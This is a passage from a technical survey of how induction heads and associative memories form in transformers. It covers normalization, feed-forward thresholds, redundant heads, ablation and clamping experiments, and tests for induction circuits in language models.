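| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.001 |

In the unnormalized memory, the growth of α slows only as the prediction error shrinks. If the answer is always the same, that error never quite reaches zero, so α keeps growing. With normalization, α nearly stops growing once Wx points in the direction of the right output, regardless of the remaining error.

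Normalization also reduces the advantage of common tokens. Suppose one token is 50 times as common as another, and early training has stored their pairs with strengths of 10 and 0.2. If the prediction errors are equal, each occurrence of the rare token now adds about 950 times as much strength as an occurrence of the common one. After accounting for frequency, the rare pair grows about 19 times as fast. Bietti and colleagues say they hope normalization has this effect, but they did not test it separately.

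The effect should also occur only in matrices whose output goes into a normalization step. In the common design that normalizes the stream before each block, this includes W_O² and W_F but not the key matrices, whose outputs go directly into the attention scores. In the simplified model, W_K² stored pairs more weakly for capital letters, which are rarer triggers, than for lowercase letters. This kind of normalization gives no particular reason to expect that gap to close.

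Bietti and colleagues expect layer normalization to have little effect on the first gradient steps. When W is randomly initialized, Wx has a length of about one and an overlap of about 1/√d with any output embedding. In 128 dimensions, the projection removes less than 1% of an output embedding's squared length, so the gradient is nearly the same as in Lemma 1. This argument depends on the random initialization. The three-step proof starts with W at exactly zero, where Wx has no direction and the formula is undefined unless the normalization also includes something else from the residual stream.

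The scale after normalization also matters. If h has length one and matches the correct output exactly, that output scores 1 and the other 64 characters score about 0, so its probability is only 4%. Gradient updates can still lower the wrong characters' scores, but with orthonormal output embeddings this raises the correct character's lead only from 1 to 1.008. Multiplying h by √128, as RMSNorm does, raises the probability to 99.9%.

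Even a vector of length √128 may be too short to represent the global bigram table. With orthonormal output embeddings, it can give the scores for the 65 characters a standard deviation of at most 1.4. If half the characters were a thousand times as likely as the other half, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 3.5. A learned scale or longer output embeddings can make up the difference, so we should no longer expect the weights to match the formula for W_F that stores log π(j|i) directly.

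### A memory that also cancels what it read

In a transformer, normalization acts on the whole residual stream, which contains more than the output of one memory. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) derives the gradient for this case. The gradient has the same form, with Wx replaced by v = a + Wb, where a is the rest of the stream and b is the memory's input.

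The projection now subtracts a multiple of v, including a's contribution to v. Training can therefore teach W to write the negative of a vector already in the stream. In the unnormalized model, every learned term in W_F writes an output embedding, so the earlier test for outdated embeddings checked for terms outside the span of the current ones. That test no longer works with normalization, because normalization creates such terms even when the embeddings never change.

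Ravfogel and colleagues used this gradient to explain how a model could learn to represent whether a statement is true. Their sequences have the form x y x′ y′, for example "France Paris Italy Rome", where each subject x has one correct attribute g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects a wrong first attribute can therefore predict the second with less confidence.

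The toy model has one layer, fixed uniform attention and one-hot embeddings, which are exactly orthogonal. It trains only the value matrix W. With 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, W first learned to turn each subject into its attribute. Later it also learned to subtract the subject's own embedding and the attribute's output embedding, and finally to turn each attribute back into its subject. Apart from position terms, and with all strengths set to one, the two tokens together contribute

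W(e_x + e_y) = −e_x + e_(g⁻¹(y)) + u_(g(x)) − u_y,

where e denotes input embeddings, u output embeddings and g⁻¹(y) the subject to which y belongs. If y is correct, everything cancels. If y is wrong, four separate vectors remain.

Normalization turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. At the position of y, the stream has length √2 after a correct attribute and √3 after a wrong one. The position embedding is the same in both cases, so its component after normalization is 0.71 for a true statement and 0.58 for a false one. A threshold can separate the two. Dividing by a shorter length also leaves the remaining scores larger, which sharpens the next prediction. With all strengths at 3 and the scale √d, the model gives g(x′) a probability of about 94% after a true statement and 35% after a false one.

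Without normalization, no linear test on the stream at y can separate true pairs from false ones. The streams for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same sum as the streams for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". A linear test's scores for the two true pairs therefore have the same sum as its scores for the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it.

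Removing normalization from the trained model would leave some of the difference in confidence. After a false statement, g(x) scores as high as g(x′), so the correct answer would get a probability of about 50% instead of nearly 100%. But training without normalization could not have produced these weights, because the terms that write input embeddings arise only from the projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a model without position embeddings, three gradient steps from zero weights can produce the main structure. The first step stores the attributes, and normalization already affects the second. This is compatible with Bietti and colleagues' expectation about the first steps, because the proof uses a step size proportional to the number of subjects, so one step can have the effect of many ordinary ones.

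The account partly holds in a one-layer model with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99 when all parameters are trained. The model memorized the attributes within 1,000 batches, and a linear classifier could separate true from false sequences after about 7,500. The classifier succeeded only after RMSNorm; before RMSNorm, it did no better than guessing the majority class. Part of the canceling came from the learned embeddings, in which a subject and its attribute had roughly opposite values along the main direction of variation.

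Training the attention had a larger effect. When trained only on true sequences, the toy model could still distinguish true from false, but the fully trained model could not. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to attention learning to focus on x′ and ignore the earlier pair, which only adds noise when every statement is true.

They also examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released language model. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%. A linear classifier's score for distinguishing true from false contexts rose from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The order of these changes resembles the toy model's, but in Pythia the signal developed gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalization created it. So normalization can produce this kind of signal in a small memory model,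 but the larger model doesn't seem to produce it that way. None of these experiments involved an induction head.

### Giving a pair of tokens its own output

The argument about France and Italy also applies to the choice between copying and the global table. With random triggers, that choice depends on the current and copied tokens together, and a linear memory can't give the pair its own output.

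Suppose the current token is q or t, and the induction head has copied the u or h that followed its earlier occurrence. In English, u usually follows q, and h often follows t, so the pairs "q u" and "t h" may well be ordinary text. If the pair is "q h" or "t u", the current token is probably a trigger, and the model should rely on the copied token. Together, the two unusual pairs contain the same four vectors as the two ordinary pairs, so no linear signal can be high for both unusual pairs and low for both ordinary ones.

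A feed-forward layer can solve this with thresholds. Bietti and colleagues write such a memory as

F(x) = Σ v_J σ(u_Iᵀx − b),

where I is a set of input vectors, u_I is their sum divided by the square root of their number, v_J is the vector to write, b is a threshold, and σ is zero for negative values. With ReLU, σ leaves positive values unchanged. Take one unit for "q with copied h" and one for "t with copied u", set b to 0.75, and let the stream contain just the two vectors, normalized to length one:

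| Current and copied token | Match with "q, h" | Match with "t, u" | Output of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, h | 1 | 0 | 0.25 and 0 |
| t, u | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.25 |
| q, u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| t, h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

The first unit can then write the output embedding of h, and the second can write the output embedding of u, each scaled up as needed. This gives the copied token extra support only when the pair is unusual.

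Normalization helps the threshold b reject wrong pairs when one embedding is unusually strong. If an unnormalized stream contained a copied u and the embedding of q at three times its usual strength, the stream's match with the "q, h" unit would be 2.1, and the unit would respond to the wrong pair. Normalization reduces this match to 0.67, below the threshold, while the correct pair still gives 0.89. The right threshold also depends on what else is in the stream. If the stream also contains a position and a tag of equal length, a full match gives only 0.71, so b has to be lower.

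Thresholds can also reduce the interference between stored pairs. In the larger example from the discussion of embeddings, with 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, most of the noise came from small responses by all the other pairs. The strongest overlap between one random embedding and any other is about 0.08. With one unit per token and a threshold of 0.1, the other units would output zero and that noise would disappear.

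This approach needs a separate hidden unit for every stored item. In the initial two-layer transformer of Bietti and colleagues, each feed-forward layer had 512 hidden units for 65 characters, almost eight per character. With 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a layer with four times as many hidden units as dimensions would have 16,384 units, or about one for every eight tokens. The small model also had far too few units to give each of the 4,225 pairs of characters its own. A trained layer must therefore share units between items or handle only the combinations that matter most. Bietti and colleagues leave open how training would produce such memories.

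They did observe the behavior that these units would make possible. The model often followed the induction head, but it tended to follow the global table instead when the copied token was also among the table's top predictions. The observation doesn't show which layer caused this behavior, though.

### Global statistics in feed-forward layers, context in attention

In the simplified model, the global table is stored in W_F by design, but an ordinary transformer need not store it there. According to *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, by Chen, Bruna and Bietti, training might still put it there because the feed-forward gradient is much more informative than the attention gradient at the start.

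An earlier version, *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied the question by removing parts of trained weights. In its synthetic task, a common but uninformative token sometimes replaced the correct answer from the context. The feed-forward layer tended to learn this global association, while attention learned to find the answer in the context. Removing the relevant feed-forward components could therefore improve in-context predictions. Chen, Bruna and Bietti found similar effects in pretrained Pythia models on simple reasoning tasks, where truncating feed-forward weights could make the specific answer more likely relative to a generic continuation.

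These ablations are more useful to a reader of the theory than a recall score because they test what a layer contributes to predictions. They support a tendency for each kind of layer to serve one function, but not a strict rule.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, describe a case in which a feed-forward layer is itself part of the in-context circuit. The next token in their sequences depends on several earlier tokens, and the rule changes from sequence to sequence. Each part of their two-layer transformer has a role in finding it:

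- Relative positions let the first layer's heads look a fixed number of tokens back, wherever they are in the text.
- Several heads together copy a window of earlier tokens to each position.
- The feed-forward layer, with normalization, selects the tokens in the window that matter and combines them into one feature.
- The second attention layer compares this feature with those at earlier positions and uses the matches to predict the next token.

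This is an induction head that matches a combination of tokens instead of a single one. Here the feed-forward layer between the two attention layers stores no global table, so removing it would damage in-context predictions.

The theorem covers more components than most, but it assumes they are trained in separate stages with infinitely small steps, starting with the feed-forward layer, then the first attention layer, then the second. The rule is also new in every sequence, so there is no fixed table for the circuit to compete with. The result therefore provides little evidence about how a model would divide the two kinds of prediction between its layers if both were available.

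Relative positions matter for the simplified model as well. When Wang and Sato trained it with relative positions on sequences of 256 tokens, W_K¹ stored over 90% of the intended pairs. With absolute positions, it missed most of the pairs beyond position 128.

### Adding the two predictions

Wang and Sato also calculated what a transformer predicts if the two sources of information stay separate. They built the feed-forward layer by hand, with one ReLU unit per token. Each unit detects its token and writes the logarithms of that token's global next-token probabilities. The induction head supplies the other term. For a current token q, the score of a possible next token v is approximately

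ξ_v ≈ log π(v|q) + τ₃ f(v) / Σ_v′ f(v′).

Here f(v) is the number of times v has followed q in the text so far, and τ₃ is the strength of the output memory. The formula omits a small correction for texts that begin with q, where the first position carries the wrong tag. It also holds only when both attention heads focus sharply, because with weaker attention the positions of the earlier pairs affect the scores too.

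Suppose the current token is t, which b has followed three times and c once in this text. With τ₃ = 8, the scores are:

| Next token | Global probability | Its logarithm | Share in context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.75 | −0.9 |
| c | 1% | −4.6 | 0.25 | −2.6 |
| h | 40% | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The copied b and the usual successor h have almost the same score. If c, rather than b, had followed t three times, it would score 1.4 and win clearly, because c already has a higher value than b in the global table.

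The context term depends on the share of earlier t's that were followed by b, not on their number, so a single earlier "t b" gives b the full 8 points, just as ten would. But one occurrence may be chance, while ten almost certainly mean that t is a trigger, so a model that uses this evidence well has to depart from the formula. A feed-forward layer that reads only the current token can't make this correction.

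Wang and Sato note that the global term can only suppress a token, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. However, adding the same constant to every score would make many of them positive without changing any prediction. The lower limit they set for pairs that never occur in training matters more in practice. If that limit were one in a million, τ₃ would have to exceed 12.9 before a new pair could outscore h in the example.

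They tested the formula with a two-layer transformer trained on pairs of capitals and countries from a standard set of word analogies, with 232 different words. Each test prompt repeated a capital with two wrong partners, B₁ and B₂, in varying proportions, then ended with the capital alone. Across 1,000 prompts, the model chose B₁ more often as its share grew, and its preference switched from B₂ to B₁ when the two were about equally frequent.

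The model also fell back on global knowledge more often when B₁ and B₂ were equally frequent, which fits the formula, since each then gets only half of τ₃. But it also did so when one of them filled almost the whole context, where the formula predicts the opposite because the dominant partner gets nearly all of τ₃. The test is therefore better evidence that the two sources compete than for the formula's exact sum. It also measured only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show that the two terms came from different layers.

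### Extending the 28-dimensional theory

Musat and colleagues leave layer normalization and nonlinear feed-forward layers out of their main analysis. They state that their results extend naturally to transformers with these components, and discuss the extension in appendix A.5. The relabelings and position shifts in their main proof amount to rotations of the embeddings, so a new component fits the proof if rotating its input simply rotates its output.

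Dividing a vector by its length preserves the symmetry in this argument, because rotation doesn't change the length and the model can therefore rotate and normalize in either order. The attention weights could stay in the same 28-dimensional family, although they would follow a different path through it. Layer normalization used in practice can break the symmetry if its learned scales differ between coordinates, or if it subtracts the average of the entries and the rotations change that average.

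The symmetry argument is harder to extend to feed-forward layers, because ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately. It still works if relabeling the tokens only swaps the units, as it would in a layer that has one identical unit per token and pairs its outputs with tokens in the same way. A layer with random initial weights doesn't have this symmetry. Shifts of position are harder still, because they can rotate the position embeddings by any angle. A finite set of ReLU units can't be exactly symmetric under all of those rotations unless its thresholds don't depend on position.

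Extending the theorem to feed-forward layers therefore requires a symmetric starting point, much as the original theorem requires weights that start inside the family. Even then, 28 numbers would describe only the attention and output matrices, and the feed-forward weights would need additional numbers. All the theorem's other assumptions would still be required.

### Adding one component at a time

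A direct test would compare four versions of the simplified model: the original, one with layer normalization, one with a ReLU feed-forward layer in place of W_F, and one with both. Everything else would stay the same, including the frozen embeddings, the batches and, as far as possible, the initial weights. Training each version with several random seeds would show whether a difference between versions is larger than the usual variation between runs.

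Recall scores depend only on which output ranks first, so they can't show strong and weak pairs becoming more equal in strength. Detecting this requires comparing the strengths directly, separately for common and rare characters. For W_F, the comparison should include the terms that write something other than output embeddings.

Ablations can show whether global and in-context predictions still come from different layers. The most useful test cases have output tokens that rarely follow their triggers, because the global table and the induction head give the same answer when the output token is a common successor.

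| What to remove after training | Result if the roles are separate | Sign that they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the feed-forward layer | ordinary predictions get worse, copying survives | copying gets worse too |
| Output of the induction head | copying fails, ordinary predictions survive | ordinary predictions get worse too |
| The head's output, but only from the feed-forward layer's input | little change | the model chooses less well between copying and the table |

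The last row is the most informative about the nonlinear layer. The head still adds its copied token to the final scores, so any damage must come from the feed-forward layer losing access to that token. Damage should be small with fixed triggers, because the current token alone determines whether the model should copy. With random triggers, the layer can benefit from using both tokens, so some overlap is likely.

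In versions with normalization, the ablation has to keep the original scaling factor. Suppose the feed-forward layer writes a vector of length 10 and the head writes a perpendicular one of length 6. Removing the head shortens their sum from 11.7 to 10, and if the model then normalizes again, every remaining score rises by 17%. The feed-forward layer's prediction would appear stronger without the head, although the layer's output had not changed.

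In a deeper model, the result also depends on which feed-forward layer one removes. A layer before the induction head can affect what the head matches, as in the circuit of Chen, Sheen and colleagues. It can also help build the meaning of a word from its pieces. Removing all feed-forward layers at once would make these effects hard to separate from the loss of the global table, so each layer needs its own ablation.

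## More heads and more layers

In a two-layer model with one head per layer, only one pair of heads can form an induction circuit, so researchers know from the design which associations to look for in each matrix. A model with two layers of eight heads has 64 possible pairs, and one with twelve layers of twelve heads has 9,504.

Several heads can also share the copying. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so the loss depends only on the sum. If two heads attend to the same position and each copies a different half of the 65 characters, each head's output matrix has a recall score of about 0.5, even though together they copy every character. The two heads could also split the output for each character 50–50 or 90–10 and give the same predictions.

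Having several first-layer heads also makes the matching step ambiguous. Each previous-token head has its own value and output matrices, so each writes its own version of the tag "after k". A second-layer head can match against any of these tags or a mixture of them, and the target for W_K² depends on which tags it matches.

Bietti and colleagues saw this redundancy when they trained a version of their two-layer model with four heads per layer. One first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to previous tokens, while the induction behavior was spread over the second-layer heads. The evidence is a set of attention maps, which show where heads attend but not how much each contributes to the prediction. Bietti and colleagues also note that a mechanism may appear in different heads in different runs, and that identifying it usually requires intervening on the model.

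### Redundant induction heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, carried out such interventions on a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. The model has to supply the repeated image's label. The labels change between sequences, so it has to look them up in the context.

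Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, because the model gave about equal weight to the two labels in the context. It then rose sharply to 99.99% as several second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label. Head 3 was the earliest and strongest of them. Singh and colleagues then set the outputs of different second-layer heads to zero:

| Second-layer heads left active | Accuracy |
|---|---|
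| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except head 3 | about 98% |
| Only head 3 | about 98% |
| Only head 2 | 75% |
| Only head 5 | 65% |

Head 3 can do nearly the whole task alone, and so can the other seven heads together. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect. Someone who removed heads only one at a time might wrongly conclude that the seven do nothing and that head 3 does very little.

The extra heads mainly made learning faster. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, the model still reached near-perfect accuracy whichever head they chose, but it took longer. With Head 3 and any one other head active, the model learned almost as fast as with the full set. A one-head model can therefore be a fair guide to which circuit forms even if it predicts the timing poorly.

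The heads are not exact duplicates either. Head 3 gave the wrong answer for 58 of the 78,400 training sequences even when its attention was forced onto the correct label. Its errors were more common on two of the five labels, which heads 1 and 5 copied almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. For instance, the other heads tended to do worse than usual on the sequences that head 3 got wrong when used alone.

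### How the two layers connect

Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Singh and colleagues tested which second-layer heads used them by leaving one head active in each layer and trying every combination. First-layer head 1 worked with second-layer head 3, head 2 with heads 1, 2 and 3, and head 5 with heads 1 and 3. The best pair reached 90% accuracy when the second layer's value vectors were kept as they were in the intact model. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads can therefore be many-to-many.

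A common measure of such connections uses only the weights. It multiplies one head's output matrix by another's input matrix and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. In this model it identified the strongest connections, but its results were much noisier overall than those from ablation.

The first layer also had a function that the simplified model lacks. Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads while restoring either the second layer's attention weights or its value vectors to their original state:

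| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads matter for where the second layer attends, as expected, while the other five heads matter for what it copies. In the simplified model, by contrast, the induction head copies the plain token, and the first layer only supplies tags for matching.

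With attention restored, removing all eight heads also did less damage than removing five of them. Singh and colleagues suggest, based on a related test, that the previous-token heads can interfere with the copied values. If so, removing them along with the other five removes a source of error. Ablating only part of a circuit can therefore make that part seem more important than it is.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

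Singh and colleagues used clamping to study how a model's parts depended on one another while they were forming, which ablating a finished model does not show. They replaced the activations of one part with ideal ones from the start of training and let the rest of the model learn.

As a small example, suppose a model must learn three numbers a, b and c whose product should be 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc), so a changes slowly while b and c are small. If all three start at 0.1, the product is only 0.001 and the loss starts on a plateau. Clamping c at 1 raises the initial product to 0.01 and shortens the plateau. Clamping b at 1 as well leaves only a to learn, and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

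The transformer behaved in much the same way, with head 3 as the only active induction head:

| Clamped part | Part left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
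| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to an exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop comes mainly from three interacting parts: the first layer, the matching step and the copying step. These correspond closely to the functions of W_K¹, W_K² and W_O². The simplified model's three-way division therefore also applies to a network with layer normalization and eight first-layer heads, although this test used only one induction head.

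The 50% plateau also fits the finding that copying comes before focused attention, because the model was already repeating labels from the context, but not reliably the correct one. However, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the predictions at that stage, so the early copying may not have come from the matrix the induction head later used.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because clamping weights gave misleading results. In the weight-clamping experiment, they took first layers from fully trained models and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization, even though all the first layers had working previous-token heads. A second layer has to learn the particular directions in which the first layer writes, and these differ between runs, so a target matrix calculated for one run can't serve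 as the standard for another.

Clamping also showed that more image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. The three-part division held across five initializations. The data effects held in most of them, though copying sometimes took no longer to learn with 15 labels than with 10.

Later work studies models that could use more than one strategy. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a case in which in-context learning appears and then fades as a rival strategy takes over. It finds that strategies can help each other form as well as compete, and that in-context learning persists if the query example matches the one in the context. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), other work from 2025 showed that competing strategies can reuse the same induction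 heads. A head that looks unchanged may therefore be part of a different strategy later in training.

### Three circuits that solve the same task

Extra layers create competition even with one head in each, as in the earlier example of three-layer models whose initial weights determined which two layers formed the circuit. The names that Musat and colleagues gave the weight directions show what the three possible circuits share:

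| Circuit | Attend to the previous token | Match the query | Read out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | α, in layer 1 | β, in layer 2 | γ, from layer 2 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | α, in layer 1 | β′, in layer 3 | γ′, from layer 3 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | α′, in layer 2 | β″, in layer 3 | γ′, from layer 3 |

They trained several thousand models on sequences of four token pairs and a query. Each model started with random strengths between 0 and 0.6 for β and β″, and with zero in every other direction of the invariant manifold. After training, they kept one circuit at a time and called the circuit with the lowest loss the winner.

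Whether a circuit won sometimes seemed to depend on the initial size of weights outside it. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 seemed to benefit from a large β, which it does not contain. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both a large β and a large β″, although β″ is part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3. That circuit tended to win when β″ was large, as one would expect.

The product abc suggests why. A large b increases the gradients on a and c but does not speed up its own growth. Similarly, a large β can help α grow, and layers 1 and 3 also use α. This is an inference from the small example, which Musat and colleagues did not test. They propose that a large β″ is needed because it indirectly helps layers 1 and 2 win, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The training curves of 12 models appear to agree with this account.

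The boundaries between outcomes also follow from what the circuits share. Where the circuit in layers 2 and 3 bordered either of the others, a slight change in the starting strengths changed which circuit won. The boundary between the other two was less sharp because they both use α and do their matching in different layers, so they can grow together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3, however, needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs layer 2 to match the query.

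The sharp boundaries may not appear in an ordinary model. Muşat and colleagues fixed the value maps and, after every step, projected the weights onto the seven directions in the table. The test for a winner also selects a single circuit even if the model uses a mixture. With a second head in layer 2, that layer could do both jobs at once, which should reduce the conflict. The two-layer model of Muşat and colleagues allowed only one such circuit, so the circuit's smooth growth gives no information about this kind of competition.

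### Matching more than one preceding token

Additional heads can be useful. A basic induction head matches only the current token, which is enough for the bigram task of Bietti and colleagues. But in ordinary text, the last two or three tokens often predict the next one much better than the last token alone.

In an early study, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that each follow a new table of transition probabilities. The transformers learned to estimate the next token's probabilities from the pairs of adjacent tokens in the context. They first predicted every token with equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens, and then switched rapidly to using pairs. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the single-token solution may delay the better one. They also extended the task to longer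 contexts. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that their study assumes unlimited training data and does not test whether the model still works when the distribution of tables changes.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how several heads can match a context of k tokens without the feed-forward layer in the circuit of Chen, Sheen and colleagues. Each of k first-layer heads again copies the token at one fixed distance, and a single second-layer head compares these copies with the last k tokens of the text. An earlier position s gets the score

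score(s) = β₁ [last token matches] + β₂ [second-to-last token matches] + …,

where each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The head then gives position s a weight proportional to e^score(s) and copies the token there.

Suppose a text ends in "a b". Earlier, c followed "a b" once, and d followed b three times after some letter other than a. Another 12 positions match on neither token and hold neither c nor d. The predictions depend on the number of first-layer heads and on the strengths β:

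| First-layer heads | Strength of each match | Probability of c | Probability of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the last token | 3 | 22% | 65% |
| Two, for the last two tokens | 3 | 85% | 13% |
| Two, for the last two tokens | 1 | 27% | 30% |

With strong matching, the additional head changes the answer from d to c. With weak matching, the head relies more on partial matches and general frequencies, which can be useful because exact matches of long contexts are rare. If there are five equally common tokens, a text of 64 tokens contains each of the 25 possible pairs about 2.5 times. If there are 65 different characters, a text of 256 characters contains each of the 4,225 possible pairs only 0.06 times on average.

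D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on the five-token case with k = 2. One was a standard two-layer transformer with layer normalization, an MLP and learned token embeddings. On data where contexts with the same last token have related successors, one first-layer head copied the last token, another copied the token before it, and the second layer attended to both full and partial matches. In the models whose weights they could read directly, the last token had the larger matching strength. A hand-built version in which only β₁ and β₂ were trained predicted as well as the fully trained models.

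How much the model used partial matches depended on the task and the input format. When the contexts were unrelated and each text began with a start token, the second layer attended only to exact matches and the start token. The start token adds the same small probability to every possible answer, which keeps the model from being overconfident after one or two examples. None of these sequences had a fixed global table, so the results do not show how longer matching competes with memorized statistics.

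Counting previous-token heads at different distances can underestimate how many tokens a model matches. It would do so for two constructions described in *What One Cannot, Two Can*. One uses the two first-layer heads described earlier and can match a context of any length. The other is older and has one head in each of three layers.

### Why single ablations can mislead

A two-head example shows how large the error can be. In the earlier case, an output token with a global probability of 0.1% needed about 6 extra points to overtake a rival at 40%. In this example, two induction heads each add 8 points to that token.

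| Heads left active | Points added | Probability of the correct token | Loss | Correct token ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | yes |
| Either one | 8 | 75% | 0.29 | yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 | no |

Removing either head alone leaves accuracy at 100%, while removing both reduces it to zero. The loss is more sensitive than accuracy, but the increases from removing each head alone add up to only 0.58 points, about 8% of the 6.9-point increase from removing both.

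Heads that depend on each other produce the opposite error. If a model has one previous-token head and one induction head, removing either destroys the circuit, so the effects of removing each head alone add up to about twice the effect of removing both. Comparing that sum with the joint effect helps distinguish heads that can replace each other from heads that depend on each other.

For a model with several heads per layer, the test could go as follows:

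1. Choose texts that require the circuit. The correct token should be unlikely under the global table. To test longer matching, include texts in which the last token alone points to the wrong answer.
2. Score every head for its attention to each recent position and to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.
3. Measure the heads as a group. For each head, multiply its attention to the correct position by the number of points it adds to the correct token when it attends there fully, then add up the results. This total stays the same if heads merely divide the copying differently.
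4. Remove each head alone, then the whole group, then all but one of the group. Also add the heads back in order of strength. Eight heads have 255 possible groups, but this last series takes only eight runs.
5. Remove equally large groups of other heads from the same layers, to check that the damage is specific to the circuit.
6. Repeat the training from several random seeds, and compare heads by what they do, not by their numbers.

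A head that fails on its own may still be useful, since it might supply a part that other heads need. Musat and colleagues found this at the level of individual weight directions. They trained two five-layer models to follow a chain of two lookups, then removed directions one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. In one model, seven directions were enough for 92% accuracy, against 94% for the whole model. Four of the seven made up the expected circuit, but reached only 59% alone. In the other model, the circuit used different layers, and its four expected directions reached 72%, against 84% with one more direction. Testing only for the expected circuit would have found it in both models but missed part of how they solved the task.

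## Testing the conclusions in language models

Ordinary language models are trained without the chosen trigger tokens, frozen embeddings and limited number of heads used in the simplified models. Researchers look for induction heads in them by measuring the loss on repeated random tokens, measuring attention to the token after an earlier match, computing scores from the weights, and running ablations. A positive result usually supports the claim that the model contains the circuit, but it is much weaker evidence that the circuit formed during training in the way the theory describes. Most of the results below concern only whether the circuit is present.

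### What the four tests measure

**Loss on repeated random tokens.** Draw T tokens at random and repeat the whole sequence once. Random tokens follow no grammar, so the model can predict the second half only by copying. The score is the average loss there,

L = −(1/T) Σ_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)), with i running from T + 1 to 2T.

With a vocabulary of 50,257 equally likely tokens, a model that can't copy has an expected loss of at least 10.8. Perfect copying brings the loss close to zero, except on the first repeated token, where nothing yet indicates that the text is repeating. A low loss shows that the model copies, but not which part of it does the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate copying component, some of which predict the second half almost perfectly. At T = 128 they have 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of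 the same size have 13 to 15 and copy less well.

**Attention to the token after an earlier match.** This test uses the same text but scores each head separately. If a_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from position i to position j, its prefix-matching score is

PS_h = (1/T) Σ_i a_h(i, i − T + 1), with i again running from T + 1 to 2T.

Position i − T + 1 holds the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. For T = 50, a head that attended equally to all visible positions would score about 0.014. The score measures only where a head attends, and a head can attend to the right token without copying it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples strengthen induction heads and found that a measure based only on attention worked less well than one that included the head's output.

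The number of induction heads also depends on the cutoff. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts heads that score above 0.3. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the heads and keeps the top K, where

K = max(min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3).

K_elbow is the rank at which the sorted scores bend most sharply, and the other two are the numbers of heads above 0.1 and 0.3. If the bend comes at rank 12, with 20 heads above 0.1 and 15 above 0.3, the rule keeps 15. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found similar distributions of scores on random sequences and on well-formed input, which eases the concern about random text, at least for the one speech language model it tested.

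**Scores read from the weights.** These need no test text. For copying, one can calculate the recall score of a head's output-value product. For matching, let P be the output-value product of a previous-token head and M the query-key product of a later head. Then

S_jk = w_E(j)ᵀ M P w_E(k)

is the score with which the current token j matches the tag "after k", and each row of S should be largest at k = j. This covers the whole vocabulary, but it establishes only what the heads would do if they received exactly these vectors.

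In an **ablation** test, researchers replace a head's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measure how much the model's performance drops. They then compare this with the drop from ablating the same number of random heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) runs this test on the top 2% of heads in each layer, setting their outputs to zero but leaving their attention weights unchanged. Ablation is the only one of the four tests that shows whether the model depends on a head. But the measured drop can be too small because other heads compensate, as the joint ablations in the previous section showed. A large drop also doesn't show that attention contributes most to the behavior. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head of Pythia-70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth lowered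 it by 2.16.

### Why scores from the weights are hardest to carry over

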